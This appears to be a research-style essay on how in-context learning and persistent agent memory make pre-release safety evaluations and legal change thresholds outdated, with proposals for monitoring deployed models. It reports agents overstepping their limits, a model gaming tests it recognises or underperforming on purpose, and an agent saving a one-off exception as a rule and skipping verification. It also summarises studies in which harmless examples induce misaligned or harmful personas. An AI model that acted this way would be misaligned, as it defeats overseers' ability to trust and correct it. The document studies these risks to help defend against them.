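If adaptation only selects among abilities that training supplied, the testers can hope to find the ability without the manual. A short text should do nearly as well as the best text that fits in the window, since it only has to identify the right task. Testers can try many prompts or fine-tune on a few examples. *Bits That Count* found that a single example is often enough to bring out much of what a model can do.

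The limit may still be hard to find. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Brainfuck programs, a library of helpers raised its score but written advice did not. Testers who had stopped after the advice would have reported a limit less than a fifth of the model's score with the library.

A follower of Fodor could insist that even the unwritten manual will only select a function the model already has. If so, the limit of the model's capabilities already existed on the day of the test, but the testers would have had to write the manual, or something as good, to find it.

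On the connectionist account, reading can build a new representation, so no list of tested skills is complete, because it would have to cover every manual anyone might write. Testers can instead measure how well the model learns from what it reads. They could invent twenty programming languages, write a manual for each, and count how many the model can use. If it learns none of them, they can be 95% confident that it would learn fewer than about 14% of languages produced in the same way, because a model that could learn 14% would fail on all twenty only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result would be weak evidence about languages built on quite different principles.

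Testers would also need to track how learning changes over time. A model that improves for an hour and then stops poses a different risk from one that is still improving after a week, though both may have the same score after the first hour.

On the Bayesian view, what a model can do in context depends on how much evidence the context supplies. The learner in the earlier table was barely better than guessing after ten examples but competent after twenty, so a tester who stopped at ten would have greatly underestimated it. It is better to test with well more examples than users are likely to supply, and to report performance at each number tested. Documents also supply evidence. Each example in the table multiplied the odds by 1.8, so twelve would multiply them by about 1,157. A line in the manual that is a thousand times likelier if `tarn` searches a list backward than if it does anything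 else is therefore worth about twelve examples. Falck and colleagues found that models depart further from Bayes' rule in longer contexts, so performance may also start to fall as examples are added.

If memory and time are the important limits, as Rule and Piantadosi argue, then testers are testing the length of the context window, the stored files and the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* concludes that a score that changes so much with the software measures the complete system, not the model alone.

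A developer can change that system without changing the weights. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills up. Agents had previously relied on compaction, in which the model replaces a long session with a summary. Results for one model's memory also don't carry over to the next model. Anthropic reports that persistent file-based memory improved performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much for its model Claude Fable 5 as for its Claude Opus 4.8.

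Most of this advice is compatible, and a well-funded tester could follow all of it. The accounts differ on when to stop testing. If adaptation only selects among abilities the model already has, a long and varied search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability. If adaptation can build abilities, the same search shows only what the model could do with the texts available at the time, and someone may publish a more effective text the next day.

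### Does a test result expire when only the text changes?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes models whose weights stay fixed after release from models whose weights change. Today, a developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, so testers examine the same model that people later use. The essay argues that this would stop being true if models updated their weights during use, and that test results would then become less valid over time.

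Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. It learns more about exploiting software flaws from conversations with security researchers. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it refuses less often. It may even come to recognize the style of a test and behave more cautiously during tests. The original report no longer describes CodeBot, even though nobody attacked it or meant to change it in these ways. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because CodeBot could learn from the tests how to pass them.

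The essay exempts models that remember earlier chats or look things up in documents, neither of which changes their weights. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Changing the weights can also damage safety training, which is stored in those same weights.

These differences are real, and another also favors the exemption. When the weights stay fixed, testers can load a copy of a user's notes into the original model and rerun the tests, and all their earlier results still apply to the contexts that produced them. If the weights change, those results describe a different model. They may still be a good guide after a small change, but the testers would have to check.

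But the exemption goes too far if it implies that a pre-release test still describes an agent with six months of notes. If CodeBot had fixed weights and a persistent memory, most of the story would stay the same. It would save what the security researchers tell it and later use those notes to answer other questions. It could also save a note that a certain team's requests are always legitimate, and then refuse that team less often. A memory enabled the agent in *Learning on the Job* to solve previously unsolved tasks, and a single manual takes our invented model from 2% to 60%, both without changing the weights that the testers examined.

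Deleting a document is a good remedy only if you know which one to delete. That is easy with the manual, but much harder if an agent has pieced a skill together from hundreds of notes, none of which looks dangerous.

A measured value of *C*(θ, *c*) remains correct as long as the weights θ don't change. But the claim that the testers' best context is at least as helpful as any in use can become false when someone adds a new manual or a file of notes grows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is therefore right that changed weights undermine more of the evidence, but new text can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

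This affects one of the remedies in the essay, which is to require that a released model stay within a measurable distance of the version that the testers examined, with new tests if it drifts too far. If regulators measured that distance in the weights, an agent that had just read the manual would have a drift of zero. They would have to measure it in behavior, on a fixed set of tasks and with the agent's current memory loaded. (Which changes should legally require new tests is a separate question.)

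The essay's author thinks that continual learning in the weights is still some way off for the most advanced models. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, the abstract of a talk at ICML 2026, Chan likewise expects such learning to cause major problems for testing and alignment, because many techniques assume a single, unchanging base model. Chan also reports work on whether in-context learning can make weight updates more precise by helping a model infer which task it is doing, and so which weights to change. If that work succeeds, a product could learn both in context and in its weights at once, and testers might struggle to tell which had produced a new ability.

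### How developers test with tools, long contexts and memory

Recent system cards show that developers already vary what they give a model during testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports many results for more than one setup. All the results in a given row of this table come from the same weights.

| Task | Basic setup | Score | Extended setup | Score |
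|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading specialized charts | No tools | 42.6% | Can run code and crop images | 86.2% |
| Writing code that reproduces a pictured machine part (1 is a perfect match) | No tools | 0.437 | Can run code and crop images | 0.843 |
| Stages reached in exploiting known software flaws, out of 16 | One uninterrupted attempt | 11.80 | Message to keep trying if it stops early | 12.61 |

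Tools roughly doubled the first two scores, while encouragement added only about 7% to the third. A tester who knew only the basic scores could not have predicted which setup would make a large difference.

The card's closest test of in-context adaptation is a biological design problem. The model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, without being told what property they measure, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. In what Anthropic calls the in-context iteration condition, the model also received eight reports on earlier attempts by an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the score of each. The reports helped several previous models on every measure except the accuracy of their predictions across all the sequences, and they helped Mythos 5.1 on that measure as well as the others. Anthropic treats this as an early sign of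 how well a model can learn from past attempts.

The models with the reports also had 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, while those without them had two hours and one million, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time and tokens. Running the models with the larger allowance and no reports would separate this effect from that of the reports. Giving every model the same reports is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't show which context helps most. Reports by a stronger model or a human expert might have raised the scores further.

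OpenAI also tests models on unpublished data, which they can't have seen before the test. In one biology test, GPT-6 Astra received laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and had to predict the rest. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's provisional level of concern of 0.60. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, which shows that removing a model's refusals doesn't always bring out its best performance. OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores, which is the right choice for an upper limit on capability.

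Another of Anthropic's tests, CoBench, uses contexts closer to those a model will meet in real work. The model gets the code, logs, internal messages and documents that existed in Anthropic's systems at a past moment, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Such a test can show what a model will do with a company's accumulated knowledge, but every company's knowledge is different, and outside testers rarely get to see it.

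Testing before release is also limited in how much context and time it can cover. Some of the coding tests in Anthropic's card fill the whole window of a million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the testers capped each run at a million tokens and did not use compaction, which lets a model summarize its work and continue. A deployed agent that uses compaction can go well past that cap. METR, an outside organization that tested the model's ability to do AI research, had access for ten business days. Anthropic says that time-limited tests may miss some of the risk from general improvements, and that even experts find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model.

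Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests the same. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which people used the model to work on difficult scientific plans. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the sixteen hours allowed without the model. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Better software might therefore improve the results with no change to the weights. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses of such models, and he doubts that this kind of test will give warning beforehand.

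Persistent memory gets the least attention. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its card on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle recurring work. For these agents, it repeated many of its alignment tests, which measure propensity, with time budgets of up to a year. OpenAI simulated the year by giving the model a deadline, a clock and a way to wait, so the model did not build up a year's worth of notes.

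One new test did give the agents a history. They worked through a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, all in the same environment, while the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without an explicit announcement. The longer history led the agents to overstep those limits more often, though none of the violations was severe. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten.

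The appendix has no corresponding test of whether a longer history makes the agents more capable. For dangerous capabilities, it refers to the results for GPT-6 Astra. The missing test makes little difference in cybersecurity, because OpenAI already puts the model in its highest category, Critical. In biology the model is one level lower, at High, and testing GPT-6 Astra without months of notes can't establish that a dot with those notes belongs at the same level.

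## How rules decide when a model has changed

A safety test covers the system as it was when tested, so any rule that requires testing must also define when a system has become a different one. Lawmakers and developers have used several criteria, including how much computation went into further training, whether the change was planned, and how much time has passed. Their rules rarely mention context windows or stored notes, so we have to infer from more general wording whether in-context adaptation or persistent memory counts as a change.

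### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

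Article 3 of the Act (European Commission online edition) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and which either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The article doesn't define a "change to an AI system", but its definitions of training data and input data help. Training data is used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", which in a language model are the weights. Input data is "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, which uses it to produce an output. A manual in the context window is input data, because the model uses it without adjusting the weights. Notes that an agent wrote last month and now rereads also seem to be input data, and if they are only that, they don't change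 the system.

Other wording in the Act supports the opposite reading, because it allows for systems that adapt after deployment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that an adapted system may give different results "for the same inputs". Whether an agent with a memory does this depends on what counts as the input. Its output is *f*(θ, *m*, *q*), where θ is the weights, *m* the notes and *q* the request. If the notes are part of the input, agents with and without notes have received different inputs, and nothing has adapted. If the notes are part of the system, the input is only the request, and the same request now gets a different answer.

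It makes more sense to treat stored notes as part of the system, because the person making the request didn't supply them and may not know they exist. A manual that a user pastes into a single session affects only that session, so it is easier to regard as input.

Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, supports this treatment of notes. It describes systems that continue to "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording doesn't mention parameters, and it fits an agent that revises its own notes. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". An agent's notes are outputs that become later inputs, although the drafters may have been thinking of systems that retrain on their own output.

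If keeping notes counts as learning, an exemption may apply. Under the 2024 wording of Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, and the Commission's online copy of Article 43 does not yet show the new text.)

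Suppose the waterworks buys a high-risk system that writes pump-control programs in the invented language. The table shows how the 2024 wording would most plausibly apply.

| Event | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator pastes the manual into one session | Probably not | The manual is input data |
| The provider adds the manual to the system's permanent instructions, which it had not planned to do | Yes, if this affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The permanent instructions are part of the system |
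| The system keeps notes, and its error rate stays within limits that the provider assessed | No | The provider determined the changes in advance |
| The system keeps notes, and its error rate rises above those limits | Probably | The change is outside the plan and affects accuracy |

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, supports much of this reading. He lists new tools, additional data sources and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may alter a system's risks. He thinks learning from users can fall under the exemption, but only within the limits of the original risk assessment.

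Checking only whether anyone altered a system can miss a change in how well it works, as one of Schnurr's examples shows. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation will be. Another system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. Although nobody has altered the alarm system, it may now perform worse because its makers tested it with the old estimates.

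But a broad definition of modification would burden companies that adapt AI systems. Someone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. If every document counted, a waterworks could become responsible for a new conformity assessment just by giving the system its own manual. Schnurr warns that too broad an interpretation would discourage companies from improving their systems. He suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such a check would suit persistent memory, in which no single note may make much difference.

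Providers have not yet had to apply these provisions. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules take effect in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### A threshold of one-third of the training compute

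Most chatbots and coding agents aren't sold as high-risk systems, so they have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind these products. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

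According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a significant change when a modification uses more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others.

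Adapting in context uses no training compute, so it can never reach the threshold. Even if the compute used for reading counted, it would be far too small. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token it reads, so it would have to read about 17 trillion tokens to reach a third of 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to fill a million-token window 17 million times.

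The threshold also excludes most retraining. If the original model trained on ten trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on more than three trillion to cross the threshold, assuming the same compute per token. Chargeishvili's FORM examples probably contain only a few million tokens, yet training on them taught a small model to write programs that usually run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the threshold is high and that only exceptional modifications will exceed it. The threshold also doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later development of a model, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines.

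The threshold is meant to decide which companies have legal duties, and it is reasonable for that purpose. Companies can usually measure or estimate compute, and a small firm that fine-tunes a model can tell that it is well below the limit. But old test results may no longer hold for a modified model, even if the law doesn't count it as new.

### Medical devices with approved plans for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software before they happen. A manufacturer applying to market a device can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should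 contain the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Suppose a program that looks for fractures in X-rays finds 92% of them. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it every three months and test each new version on 2,000 images kept out of training. The manufacturer will release a new version only if it still finds at least 92% of fractures and raises no more false alarms than before. The FDA could approve this procedure without knowing what the new weights will be.

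A device that adapts in context is harder to fit into such a plan. Suppose the weights stay fixed, but for each new X-ray the program retrieves ten similar cases from the hospital's archive and puts them in the model's context. Each hospital has its own archive, which grows whenever a radiologist confirms a diagnosis. The manufacturer can't run 2,000 test images after every new case. It could instead seek approval for the retrieval method, test it with archives from several hospitals, and repeat the test each month with the current archives. If the results got worse, a hospital could go back to an earlier archive. The FDA might also decide that the archive is just data the device processes, in which case its growth would not need a plan.

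### When developers test again

The largest AI developers have their own policies for catastrophic risks. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A similar rule applies within 30 days of the company finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

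These triggers don't include new memory or a longer context window. The regular reports could cover memory if Anthropic tested its agents with their accumulated notes, but the reports might come too late, since the note-keeping agent in the earlier example reached its developer's limit in six weeks. The separate analysis depends on a model's release, so adding memory to an existing model would not clearly require that analysis.

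Earlier policies relied more on fixed quantities. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) or after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Better memory software could have counted as progress in elicitation under Anthropic's rule, but it would not have made the next test happen sooner.

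OpenAI's framework of April 2025 came closer to covering memory. It applied to significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, including major new features, if those changes made earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Persistent memory could be such a feature, though OpenAI relied on earlier results for dangerous capabilities when it built its always-on agents.

### What the rules assume about learning

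The compute threshold fits the connectionist view that only training can change what a network knows, but not Fodor's argument, which applies to training as much as to reading. If we read the AI Act as treating all notes only as input, the Act is closer to Rey's notion of possession, because supplying a text then doesn't count as changing the model.

Plans approved in advance resemble Perfors's Bayesian account. The regulator approves a range of possible systems, and experience then selects one. This works for a fracture detector, because a few error rates describe the acceptable range well. It works much less well for an agent that may read anything, because a list of everything a text could lead it to do would be far too long to assess. If adaptation only selected among known tasks, the provider could list those tasks instead.

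Rules that require new tests as elicitation improves assume that testers may have underestimated what the model could already do. These rules are compatible with task selection, but also with new methods adding abilities. OpenAI's provision on new features and Schnurr's list of tools and prompts fit Rule and Piantadosi's account best, because both concern what the whole system can do within its limits of memory and time.

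### A rule based on measured performance

A regulator could avoid choosing between these theories by measuring performance directly. Before release, the provider would record the system's score on an agreed kind of task. It would later repeat the test with the system's current memory, tools and software. If the score had changed by more than an agreed amount, the provider would have to carry out a full evaluation, whether the cause was new weights, a longer context window or a file of notes. Schnurr also suggests that regulators could use performance thresholds where feasible, provided the thresholds don't favor a particular technology.

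Suppose an agent solves 2% of unauthorized pump-control problems at release. Each month the provider gives it 100 new problems of the same kind, and the provider must carry out a full evaluation if the agent solves seven or more. If the agent's true success rate is still 2%, a monthly test will trigger a full evaluation about 0.4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 10%, the test will detect the change 88% of the time, but if it has risen only to 5%, the test will detect it 23% of the time. Detecting small changes reliably would take more problems. The problems must also be new each time, because the agent may have saved its earlier answers.

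A test of this kind detects changes only in the abilities it measures. If the agent had learned from its notes how to exploit software flaws, its score on pump control might stay the same. A model that recognized the test could also deliberately underperform. A provider with 10,000 customers may have 10,000 different memories to test, many of them confidential. The provider could test a sample, or customers could run the test themselves and report only the scores.

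Even a monthly test with all the stored notes loaded would not cover a manual that someone publishes the next day and pastes into a single session. A rule could cover that case only by treating every session as a new system, which would make testing before use impossible. The provider must instead monitor how the model responds to new texts while people are using it.

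## What each view implies for monitoring a model in use

Text in the context window can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do, so the overseer of a released model has to look for bad conduct as well as new abilities. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often a second language model that reviews the first one's outputs and actions, and can block an action or alert a person.

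### Examples on one subject, bad advice on another

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* whether examples in the context could have the same effect without any change to the weights.

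The researchers gave models 16 examples on a single subject, such as personal finance. Each example paired an ordinary question with a reckless answer, such as telling a parent who wanted to save for a child's education to buy cryptocurrency. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o graded the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

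Without the examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. With 16 examples, all four model families (Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen) gave some, at rates of 1% to 24% depending on the model and the examples, though two of the smaller Qwen models gave none after the reckless examples. In one misaligned answer, Gemini 3 Pro said "Nothing bad will happen" to a user with no diving experience who asked what could go wrong with their plan to try out a friend's scuba gear in the ocean.

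The 24% rate, also from Gemini 3 Pro, followed examples that repeated common false beliefs, such as that the color red angers bulls, but contained no dangerous advice. Two such examples were enough to produce some misaligned answers, and the rate rose as the researchers added more. Larger models were usually at least as susceptible as smaller ones from the same family, and letting a model reason before it answered did not help.

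Afonin and colleagues think training gives a model the aims of answering safely and continuing the pattern in its context, which conflict here. In the written reasoning behind misaligned answers, 67% of samples mentioned harm, danger or recklessness, so the models often identified the problem and continued the pattern anyway. An instruction to prioritize safety cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 1%, while an instruction to prioritize the context raised it to 41%. The second instruction made little difference to Grok 4, so the explanation may fit some models better than others.

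All the examples were in a single message, and examples that build up over many turns could have a weaker or stronger effect. Examples of insecure code, which started this line of research when they were used for fine-tuning, had no effect in context on the four models that received them. Results from fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to which texts in the context will change a model's behavior.

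*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports changing a model's behavior with true, harmless text. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about someone's birthplace, favorite music and daily habits. The answers were all true of Adolf Hitler, but none concerned politics or ethics. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions eventually fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, though on a broader set of 38 questions it fell only from 91 to 74.

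Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no such change, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the change occurs only if the facts point to a character the model learned well in training. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment, Llama's output included a comment that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that the effect is "largely role-play".

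It matters less to an overseer than to a philosopher whether an agent learned recklessness from the examples or only selected a character that training had supplied. If an agent with access to a bank account plays a reckless investor, it moves real money either way. The distinction does affect the remedy, because a clear instruction or a few ordinary answers may be enough to end a role. Berczi and colleagues found that including normal assistant answers slowed the change.

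### Millière's argument about openness to context

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that language models have this weakness for the same reason they are useful. They adapt to whatever their context describes, which lets them do tasks nobody trained them for. Safety training makes some behavior less likely without erasing the abilities behind it, so the right text can make that behavior likely again. A developer could prevent this by making the model respond less to its context, but that would also make it worse at legitimate tasks. Millière concludes that alignment is "intrinsically difficult to solve" without severely reducing what the models can do. He expects longer context windows to increase the risk because they fit more text that works against the training.

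Millière considers in-context learning to be genuine learning, partly because of disputed research on gradient descent in transformers. But his conclusion requires only that context strongly influences behavior and that safety training leaves the underlying abilities in place. Someone who believes in task selection can accept both claims.

His evidence came from models of the GPT-4 generation. Afonin and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persisted in much newer models, but that the trade-off is less rigid than he thought. Gemini 3 Pro became far safer when instructed in the prompt to put safety first, which is itself a use of context. A low failure rate can still matter, as Millière points out, because people make many attempts. If each answer independently has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned answer in 100 questions is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

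### What each account tells an overseer to watch

**Task selection.** If a context only selects among tasks and characters that the model already has, the overseer should concentrate on incoming text, including users' messages, retrieved documents and tool output. The overseer should test the model again whenever someone connects a new source, such as a company's archive. Tests from before release remain a good guide to what behavior to look for, because training has already fixed what the model can select, but they could miss a harmful combination of harmless tasks. Checking each item separately for dangerous content isn't enough either, because six individually harmless facts can together lead the model to adopt a harmful character.

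If, as Fodor's argument implies, a model builds every new thought from concepts it already has, someone who shares those concepts could in principle translate the notes it keeps. In practice, models invent their own shorthand, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played unfamiliar games, so an overseer could require an agent to define each new label on first use. Carey's account of counting suggests that these definitions may not be enough, because a label may get its meaning from its place among other labels. The overseer would then also have to study how the agent uses the label.

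If reading can build new internal representations, as the connectionist account holds, the overseer should also inspect the model's activations. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, finds that developers are starting to use simple tools for this, such as linear probes, in some products. A linear probe looks for a particular pattern in the activations. More advanced methods are still too immature for most safety-critical uses.

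In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored how far the model treated each situation as a test and acted accordingly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

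The models that Lepori and colleagues studied formed representations but made little use of them, so an alarm based on activations alone could be false. A probe built before release may also miss a representation that first forms months later, so the overseer should check probes against recordings of long, real sessions. The recordings have to include the activations or enough information to recompute them, since the originals disappear when the session ends.

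**The Bayesian account.** On this view, evidence accumulates, and no single message need have much effect. As an invented example, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 4,096 on playing a certain character, and each fact it reads multiplies those odds by four. The probability that it plays the character is 1.5% after three facts, 6% after four, 50% after six and 98% after nine. An overseer who tests after every ten facts would see the change only once it was nearly complete. Testing after each fact would show the probability rising while it was still low.

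The overseer should therefore schedule tests by the amount of relevant text as well as by the calendar. Knowing beforehand how much text a change requires would also help. Berczi and colleagues are developing a test that counts how many harmless examples it takes to bring out a harmful character.

Each note an agent saves should include its source. Falck and colleagues found that models can treat their own output as new evidence, so an agent that saves a guess and rereads it several times may become more confident without learning anything. A simple Bayesian forecast would not predict this drift or changes that depend on the order of the notes.

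**Limits of memory and time.** If these limits are what matter, as Rule and Piantadosi argue, the overseer should measure the whole system's performance over long sessions. The overseer should also log the procedures the agent names and saves, the tools it uses and the size of its memory. Any change to the surrounding software is a reason to test again.

Saved procedures need particular attention. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an "audit debt" that grows each time a procedure is reused, because each reuse relies on a check that someone made under different conditions. For example, the agent might test its routine `since_last`, which finds the transactions after the latest withdrawal, only on accounts with a withdrawal, then months later run it on an account without one and trust the result.

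A model's behavior can also change in ways that performance scores don't show. For example, Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents completed more tasks but often skipped checking their results.

| Account | What to log or inspect | When to test again | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task selection | All text entering the context | When someone connects a new source | Harmful combinations of harmless tasks |
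| Fodor's argument | Notes, with a definition for each new label | When the agent starts using new labels | Labels that get their meaning from other labels |
| Connectionist | Activations during long sessions | When the model starts a new kind of work | Representations that no probe was built to find |
| Bayesian | The amount and source of relevant text | After a set amount of new text | Effects of order, and of the agent rereading its own guesses |
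| Limits of memory and time | Saved procedures, tools and performance over a session | When the software or memory changes | Worse conduct with equal or better performance |

### An agent that keeps notes for three months

Suppose the waterworks from the earlier examples uses an agent to maintain its pump-control programs for 90 days. The agent has the manual for the invented language, and its weights stay fixed. It writes 30 notes a day, or 2,700 in all.

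In the first month, most of the notes concern error messages and useful routines. In the second month, an engineer in a hurry tells the agent to skip the simulator for one small repair, and the agent saves a note that small repairs don't need the simulator. In the third month, the agent condenses its notes to save space, keeping the rule but leaving out the engineer's name and the reason for the exception. The agent now finishes more jobs each day and tests fewer of them.

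Anyone who read the incoming messages would have found a reasonable request about a single job. By the last day, the notes contained a general rule, and someone reading them would have no way to tell where it came from. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a paper on AI companions, points out that users who inspect an agent's memory can see what it contains now, but not what the agent discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. The waterworks should therefore keep every version of the notes, with the date and source of each entry.

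The agent's operator can't expect its staff to read all 2,700 notes, which would take 90 hours at two minutes each. If 20 of the notes encourage the agent to skip the simulator, a reviewer who reads a random 5% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 5%. The agent's actions are even harder to keep up with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents producing intermediate steps and outputs "faster than [users] can meaningfully review them".

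Testing the agent's behavior requires less reading. The waterworks can load a copy of the notes into a test system and give it some repair jobs, then give the same jobs to the same model without the notes. If only the version with notes skips the simulator, the notes are the cause. Staff can then remove half the notes, run the jobs again and continue with whichever half produces the behavior. If a single note causes it, they will find that note in at most twelve rounds, because 2¹² is more than 2,700. Each round needs several jobs, since the model's choices are partly random. If many notes each have a small influence, this search may fail, and restoring an earlier version of the notes would be the better remedy.

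The waterworks should probably run this comparison weekly, or about every 210 notes, and again whenever the agent condenses its memory, because an agent that does well in the first month may do worse by the third. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but performance eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory. The damage depended on how much the model had written, not on any one bad entry. In OpenAI's tests, a longer history likewise led its always-on agents to overstep their limits more often.

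Even weekly tests would miss a note that matters only in rare conditions. If none of the test jobs involves a burst water main, the waterworks won't find out what the agent has concluded about emergencies.

### Readable notes and changed weights

The agent could have stored the same lessons by changing its weights every night. Subramani and colleagues (2026) explain why this would be harder to oversee in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in their LessWrong series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. They consider how tightly updates are bounded, meaning how far the agent can drift from the version the developer tested, and how easily people can read the updates. Text memories are usually readable, and a developer can delete them if the agent drifts too far. Researchers can seldom read weight changes, and there may be no limit to how far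 those changes can move the agent from the tested version.

CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant whose weights changed with use, became less safe by accident. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that malicious users could also cause such drift on purpose, and suggests monitoring models after release as one response.

Changes to the weights can also be harder to reverse. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then tried to restore its normal behavior by putting ordinary assistant answers in its context. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. If the facts had been in the context instead, the researchers could have deleted them.

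Subramani and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent's goals might change as it works. The first is that an agent learning to succeed at its job may learn bad conduct if the job rewards it. They compare this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. The second is that an agent may notice a conflict between its goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, and settle it by ranking one above the other. A model without lasting memory loses this conclusion when the session ends, but an agent with memory can save it and apply it to every later job. If the conclusion is in text, a monitor may find it before the agent acts on it.

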